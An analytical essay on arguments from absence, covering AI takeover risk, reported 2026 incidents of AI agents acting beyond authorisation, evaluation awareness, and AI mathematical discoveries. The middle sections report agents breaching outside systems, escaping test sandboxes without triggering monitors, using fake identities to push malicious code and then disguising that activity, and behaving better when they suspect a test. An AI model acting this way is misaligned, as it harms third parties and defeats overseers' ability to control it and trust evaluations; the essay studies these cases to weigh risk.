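Kipping notes that there is no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning, so nobody can be certain that any row is right. If you think there is an even chance that one of the rows with tiny numbers is right, averaging the answers gives a probability of about 0.25 that one civilisation in a thousand grows vast. If you give those rows a one in five chance, the average is 0.4.

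The argument is therefore modest evidence against vast civilisations, not the million-to-one evidence that the calculation seems to provide. Even if the civilisations had a billion times as many people, the averages would stay at 0.25 and 0.4, because the remaining doubt is about the rule.

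## No AI has taken over so far

People have warned for decades that machines might take control from us, and no machine has. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI has become far more capable since then. More than a billion people use it, and companies run large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Since no takeover has followed, doubters conclude that the danger of one is probably small.

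The argument is strongest against theories that predict early trouble. If every AI able to make plans would try to gain power, billions of uses should have produced some attempts by now, even clumsy ones. Most of the time, models do roughly what people ask. Anyone who expected the first chatbots to turn against their developers should have changed their mind.

Doubters can add that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

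This record is a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that clever people are worried, but a much weaker reason to dismiss their arguments. Ehrlich's forecast failed because the decade it covered ended without the mass starvation he predicted. Most warnings about takeover concern AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built, so those warnings are still untested.

The record is also only four years long if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If nobody could miss a takeover, the limit of 3/(Td) allows any steady rate below 0.75 takeovers a year. A rate just under that would mean a 53% chance of a takeover in any given year.

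Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have had 200 billion conversations with AI since ChatGPT came out, the limit is one takeover per 67 billion conversations. Another 200 billion conversations over the next four years would again allow three takeovers. Someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a million may be right, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from something other than the years without a takeover.

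### If nobody would be left to notice

Some people reject the argument altogether because nobody would be here to observe a takeover. This objection is partly mistaken, because AI systems could gain lasting control without killing everyone. In that case, most people would still be alive and would know they had lost control.

The objection is only slightly stronger for a takeover that killed everyone. According to Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow, survival is evidence of safety even for those who could not have observed anything else. Suppose we start with even odds between no risk and a 20% risk of extinction every year. With a 20% annual risk, the probability of surviving four years is 0.41, so surviving that long lowers the probability that the risk is 20% from 0.50 to 0.29. Thomas's reply could fail for someone who accepts SSA and thinks that observers were very unlikely to appear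 before the danger was over. That second belief is false for AI, because billions of people were alive before anyone had built one.

The remaining worry is that a takeover might be hard to detect. An AI might prepare for one in secret, or people might hand over control so gradually that nobody could say when they lost it. In both cases observers would exist but might not recognise what was happening.

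### A risk that doubles every year

The objection about opportunity is much stronger. To take over, an AI would probably have to carry out long plans, acquire money and computers, and stop people from switching it off. In September 2026 METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Taking over the world is presumably harder. If so, the models of the past four years had almost no opportunity to take over, whether or not they would have tried.

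Nobody has precisely measured what current AI models can do. In June, METR tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

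An example with invented numbers shows how much opportunity matters. Suppose four views are equally likely at the start of 2023. On the first view, takeover is impossible. On the second, the rate is steady at about 0.019 takeovers a year. On the third, the rate is 0.005 in 2023 but doubles every year as AI becomes more capable. On the fourth, the rate is steady at 0.5 a year.

| View | Probability of four quiet years, 2023–2026 | Probability of the view afterwards, from 0.25 | Probability of a takeover in 2027–2030 |
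|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Low and steady | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Doubling every year | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| High and steady | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Four years without a takeover are strong evidence against a high, steady rate. They don't help us choose between a low, steady rate and a doubling one, because both predict 0.075 takeovers over that period. Yet the forecasts from these two views differ almost tenfold for the next four years. Someone who assumes a constant rate has ruled out the doubling view before looking at the evidence. Averaged over all four views, the chance of a takeover in 2027–2030 falls from 41% to 28%, entirely because the high, steady rate has become so improbable.

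More years without a takeover would count against the doubling view, but slowly. On that view, each year carries slightly more risk than all earlier years combined, and the probability of no takeover does not fall below 5% until 2032. By then, if the view is right, there is a 92% chance that a takeover has already happened. The yearly risk could rise even faster if AI speeds up AI research.

The risk of a takeover could also fall as AI becomes more capable. Aircraft have become much more powerful since the 1950s, while fatal accidents per flight have become far rarer, because investigators learned from each crash. A doubter may reasonably expect AI safety research to have a similar effect. The years without a takeover can't show whether the risk will rise or fall, so we need other evidence.

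### The incidents of 2026

The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons why engineers neglected safety warnings. The record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failure on each flight would complete nine flights 39% of the time. Better evidence was available from several earlier shuttle flights, where hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters. The failure of such a seal destroyed Challenger.

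The damaged seals were precursors of the disaster. In 2026 AI developers disclosed many incidents in which agents did things no one had authorised, and these are possible precursors of a takeover. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

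In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected.

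The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. All 19 occurred in ten of the runs, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) that one agent invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

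Stokel-Walker quotes two experts who interpret the case differently. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, blames the people who released the agents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of the instructions contained mistakes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, finds it more striking that agents from several developers chose routes nobody had authorised. He says the companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent this "and they still can't do it".

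Both points are sound, and they concern different steps towards a takeover. The incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes act against people's wishes and deceive people when that helps with a task. The record therefore no longer supports arguments that rely on AI always doing as it is told. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI would seek lasting control or could keep it. In the cases described here, the agents seem to have been pursuing tasks people had given them, and people could stop them. We should expect such accidents from capable software with loose limits even if a takeover were impossible.

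No one knows how to estimate the chance of a large incident from the number of small ones. Seismologists can do this for earthquakes because, in most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. No such rule connects breaches of a test environment with the loss of human control, and a takeover might need abilities that make it a different kind of event from those breaches.

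Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with its makers' intentions) from "very low" to low, citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with a rating of "low" for the next model, but thought that such ratings are in the end "a function of vibes".

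### How many incidents go unnoticed

The Medicare breach stayed out of public view for months, and other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's search shows how hard they can be to find. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in those tests, seven months after it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

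The search found all four known cases again, which is a good check on it, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. This search also covered only cases that involved the internet.

Better models may be harder to catch. In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, if detection gets worse as models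 become more capable, the number of recorded incidents could fall partly because monitors miss a larger share of incidents.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers can give a model opportunities to misbehave and see what it does, instead of waiting for accidents. Anthropic did this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

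If the tests are a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere, this is a big improvement in a few months. It also shows that more capable models don't necessarily behave worse, which counts against the simplest version of the rising-risk view. But Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

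*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a general decline in how easily people can oversee models. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

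A dangerous model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model passes 99% of tests and a dangerous one passes 30% of the tests it doesn't suspect. If the dangerous model never suspects a test, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 3.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 77%. If it suspects 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, it passes 97% overall, and a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 50.5%. Ten passes in a row would raise it to 55%.

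These are worst-case assumptions, and the 96% figure does not show that they are true. A model can consider whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The important question is how much suspicion changes behaviour, and there is little evidence on that so far. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one sentence to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

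*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. Anthropic's own figures do not settle the question. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained strong signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not report whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

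Bad behaviour in a test is much better evidence than good behaviour, even if the model thinks the situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of failure. Anthropic's incidents support this advice, because the supposed simulation in those cases was the real internet.

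Developers themselves rely on an argument from absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report acknowledges two of the main weaknesses of that inference, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

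### No fire alarm

If the absence of an AI takeover so far proves little, and the precursors of one are open to dispute, people have to decide whether to act before the evidence is clear. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the evidence will never be clear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can.

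Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If people in groups had behaved the same way, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups of three, but someone did so in only three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and see only other people looking calm. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave.

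Yudkowsky predicted that AI would give no such signal. He argued that experts would always find a way to explain away each advance, and that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that people who say they will start work on AI safety when the danger is clear will start too late.

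In a discussion of the essay, one reader compared waiting for a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need 20 more on average. There is no sign that such an event is getting closer, so feeling that it is far away is not evidence that it is.

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, disputed the comparison in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). Grace argued that real fire alarms do not work as Yudkowsky supposed, because people often ignore those too. In one experiment, people who heard an alarm stayed where they were and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Most dangers have no alarm. People came to worry about the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear weapons as evidence built up, discussion spread and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early. Grace admitted that this process "doesn't look obviously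 up to the challenge" but did not think it hopeless. One reader replied that the world's response to COVID-19 gave little reason for confidence in it.

The events of 2026 fit Grace's description of how opinion changes. No single event convinced everybody, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk and other organisations investigated their own agents. The events also fit Yudkowsky's prediction that the warning signs would be open to dispute, since Mitchell and Hobbhahn looked at the same incidents and worried about different things. Gradual learning may be enough if clear precursors come well before the danger, but if the risk doubles every year, there may not be much time between the precursors and the danger.

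### Should regulation wait for harm?

The same disagreement appears in debates about law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected in a letter to him that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, hold that estimates of the risk from AGI mean little because there are no past data to check them against.

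There is a serious case for waiting, because rules written before anyone understands a danger may address the wrong one, and they can be costly and hard to repeal. If any sufficiently alarming guess could justify strict laws, people could ban anything. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others took a moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

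Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased towards showing little risk. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and by definition they have no record of unprecedented ones. Much of their funding comes from the industry that regulation would affect. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose, and they compare calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and oil interests once used to delay regulation.

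The tobacco comparison is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Tobacco companies were resisting evidence of deaths that had already happened, whereas nobody has evidence of a takeover. The point about disclosure is stronger, because when a company keeps its incidents to itself, everybody else is less likely to detect them. The Australian government could not have counted the Medicare breach as evidence in July or August, because it did not know about the breach then.

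Casper and colleagues separate rules that restrict what developers may build from rules that make them investigate, document and report what they find. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind now, and set out 15 aims for such laws. These rules would also help people who want to wait for more evidence, because a continued lack of evidence would be more informative with the rules in place. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring but, as Casper and colleagues complain, they don't give regulators a particular role in it.

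The remaining disagreement is about whether to restrict AI before it has caused harm. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when people can recover from the harm and learn from it, as they did with air crashes. It cannot work for a takeover, which is lasting by definition. People who want to wait would have to say in advance what lesser event they would accept as sufficient evidence, such as an agent resisting being switched off outside a test.

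## Language models had made no discoveries by early 2025

Some people who doubted language models, the programs behind chatbots, said in advance that they would accept a discovery as evidence. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised the point with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. Patel said the models had memorised almost all human knowledge but hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He added that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and that this pointed to a cure.

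Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models weren't yet skilled enough but were close, especially in biology, where knowing many facts matters more than it does in physics. He had no real answer to why their huge advantage in knowledge had not already made up for their lack of skill.

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, went further and called original discovery a crucial test that language models had failed. He suspected that there was a kind of thinking they could not do. That month the economist Alex Tabarrok returned to the question in a Marginal Revolution post, *Dwarkesh's Question*. In 2023 he had joked that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". He was now less sure, and reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

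Another possible answer was that models had contributed to discoveries without being credited. A chemist who gets a useful idea from a chatbot may not mention it in the paper. Such omissions could hide many small contributions, but people would surely have noticed if a chatbot had solved a famous problem.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern suggested that the models lacked something human researchers have. A model stops learning once its training ends, so it resembles a person who can't form new memories, and Gwern knew of no such person who had produced a major new idea. A model also does nothing between questions, whereas people's minds keep wandering. To make up for this, Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop". A program would pick two facts at random and ask a model to look for a connection, a second model would judge the result, and any good idea would go back into the store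 of facts. The loop would be expensive, because a store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guessed that daydreaming might multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke did not believe that the models were inherently incapable of new ideas. He argued in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that people also get new ideas by recombining old ones. He thought the models might need to run physical experiments or have better software around them. But he saw that mathematics was a problem for the first explanation, because proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory and the models had produced no interesting theorems either.

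The absence of discoveries supported the modest conclusion that the models of the time, used as people were using them, rarely or never made a major one. Tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots, and a major discovery would have been hard to miss. But few of those people were attempting a discovery, and the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, had been public for only five months when Wyeth wrote. The record in February 2025 would also have looked the same if language models were going to succeed after another year or two of development, so it gave almost no support to the claim that they never could.

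### Small results and a false alarm

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in December 2023, was already a possible exception. In this system, a language model writes short programs and other software scores them. FunSearch had found 512 points in a certain eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Goedecke gives little credit to systems that rely on an automatic checker. He says that if someone attached a random number generator to a program that tests for primes, nobody would call the generator clever for finding new ones.

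That comparison works for primes because they are common. About one in every 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so blind guessing soon finds one. Blind guessing would almost never produce a program that breaks a mathematical record, so much of the success must have come from the language model. Still, the record was minor, and the people running the system had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

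In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. In July, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the people who set them already knew the answers.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The proofs were correct, but a discovery must also be new, which proof checkers do not test.

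By the end of 2025 Wyeth had largely changed his mind. He wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, although he still hadn't seen a very convincing original insight from one.

### Dots one inch apart

The first famous problem fell on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place n dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight such pairs in a line and twelve in a square grid. In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid, with carefully chosen spacing, gives about

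n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found arrangements that do. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, worked out a fixed amount of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from a simplified version of the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon raised it to 0.014.

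Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems of increasing dimension, then projected the points back onto the plane. Number theorists already had all the tools this required, but few people who study arrangements of points know them.

People chose the problem as part of a set of Erdős problems OpenAI was using to test the model. According to Alon and colleagues, the model then produced the mathematics in one go, and people used another AI tool to improve the write-up. Two OpenAI researchers checked the proof before outside mathematicians did. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch reports in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI critic Gary Marcus would call the result AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.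 Gasarch sides with the mathematicians who studied the proof, although outsiders had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

Mathematicians had also been relying on an argument from absence. Nobody had beaten Erdős's grid in 80 years, and Bloom thinks this encouraged Erdős to believe that nobody could. But hardly anyone had tried. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

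According to Bloom, a good mathematician could have found the counterexample only by spending a long time on the problem, trying seriously to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, expecting other number systems to help, and knowing the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would have met all four. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks that their group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Most of the effort over eighty years had gone into trying to prove the conjecture, so the failure to find a counterexample was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

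### A counterexample that fits in a post

Two months later an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map magnifies space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. Under the conjecture, another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

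On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted this map on social media:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, and the two-dimensional question remains open.

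Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem and that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June. By the next morning someone had checked the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it separately with another proof checker, Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

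In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that brute-force search was unlikely to explain the result. For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant would have to equal zero at once, with only 120 coefficients to adjust in each of the map's three polynomials. But Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told reporters that the result mostly showed that there are a lot of polynomials, and that a bare answer teaches mathematicians little.

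A person could have found a counterexample too, using only very elementary mathematics, as Van den Essen (2026) showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985.

### From counterexamples to a proof

Both results were counterexamples, and some mathematicians took comfort in that. Gowers at first misheard the news about unit distances and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He reasoned that a computer might stumble on a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Gasarch considered the possibility that the result was a "perfect storm" that might not recur for some time. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard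 of Imperial College London, who said in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to cover the gaps with plausible filler.

That gap closed within four months. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Their position determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. By the time the proof was released, AI had also settled several well-known questions about algorithms and complexity.

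The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that several people checked it independently and that the community certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks confirmed both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines. Filler cannot pass these checks, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow.

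Alpöge played a larger part here than people had in solving the unit distance problem. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, but much stronger evidence that models can help create long and difficult proofs.

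### Were the later systems a different kind of thing?

A sceptic can reply that the systems of 2026 differed from the ones Wyeth tested. Developers had trained them far more on problems with checkable answers, given them better tools and let them use much more computing power. All of this is true, and the modest conclusion still holds, because nothing that happened in 2026 shows that the chatbots of early 2025 were making discoveries that nobody noticed.

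It does not support the stronger claim that language models could never make discoveries. OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no special proof-search software. If it counts as a language model, the claim was false. If all the changes since early 2025 make it something else, the claim may still be true of the older kind, but then it gave no basis for predicting the next few years of AI development.

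The evidence partly supports Gwern's explanation. The model searched widely. Scientific American says that it wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning, and Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, saw it try ideas from many parts of mathematics before it settled on the one that worked. Using a lot of computation to search among distant ideas therefore seems to matter. But the model did not need to daydream about random pairs of facts, because someone gave it a problem, and nobody has shown that the search must go on in the background.

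Part of Patel's question is still open, because he asked why models did not notice new connections on their own, and people supplied the question in all three of these cases. Buzzard said in July that the questions machines ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting ones. Today's dull questions don't show that AI will never ask a good one, since the same kind of inference turned out to be wrong about discoveries.

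### Why one success outweighs many failures

A single success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has drawn it out. Suppose a model that has the ability to solve a certain problem does so in 1% of attempts, while a model without it succeeds by luck once in 100,000. One success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1,000, whereas one failure multiplies them by 0.99. About 300 failures would be needed to lower the probability from 50% to 5%.

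The success has to be genuine, so it matters who checked it, what humans contributed and whether the result was new. Even a genuine success shows little about reliability. Wood warns that considering only the unit distance result leaves out all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

The 300 failures would be much weaker evidence if they had a common cause, such as a badly chosen prompt. Anthropic gives an example in its account of an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, the function in Riemann's hypothesis. Claude at first doubted its own finding, possibly because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models have limits. It reached the result after some encouraging prompts, and Anthropic says that a similarly encouraging prompt helped it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Without the encouragement, a tester might have run the same model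 many times and recorded only failures. Even with encouragement, 30 of the 60 copies of Claude that worked on the zeta function result tried and failed to develop new ideas, while two developed the ideas that mattered most.

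## No fast algorithm had been found: four questions settled in 2026

A cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on hard problems shows an employee who has failed to find a fast method for some task. He can't prove that no such method exists, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes it in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), but he can tell his boss that many famous computer scientists have failed too. Researchers had few tools for proving a problem hard, so they often reasoned in much the same way, assuming that certain well-studied problems had no fast method and working out what followed. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled four long-standing questions about fast methods, and the results provide a small check on that habit.

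### Setting the switches

In 3-SAT, you have to decide whether n switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names up to three switches, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 5 off, or switch 8 on", and is met if at least one of them is in the right position. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for problems like this one would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. People have looked for faster methods ever since. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 switches, that means about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰ attempts, but the time still grows exponentially.

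In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is a much stronger claim than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies only that no method can solve 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of effort the best methods "barely improve on brute force", and that if these methods reflect the problem's true difficulty, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP seems reasonable.

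ETH is false. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced a method that takes roughly

2^(n log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this beats 2^(cn) for every c, because log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of it on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. By October 28 two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs. The idea was evidently much harder to find than to follow.

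But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and demands). By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) concludes that no algorithm of that general type gains anything below about 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

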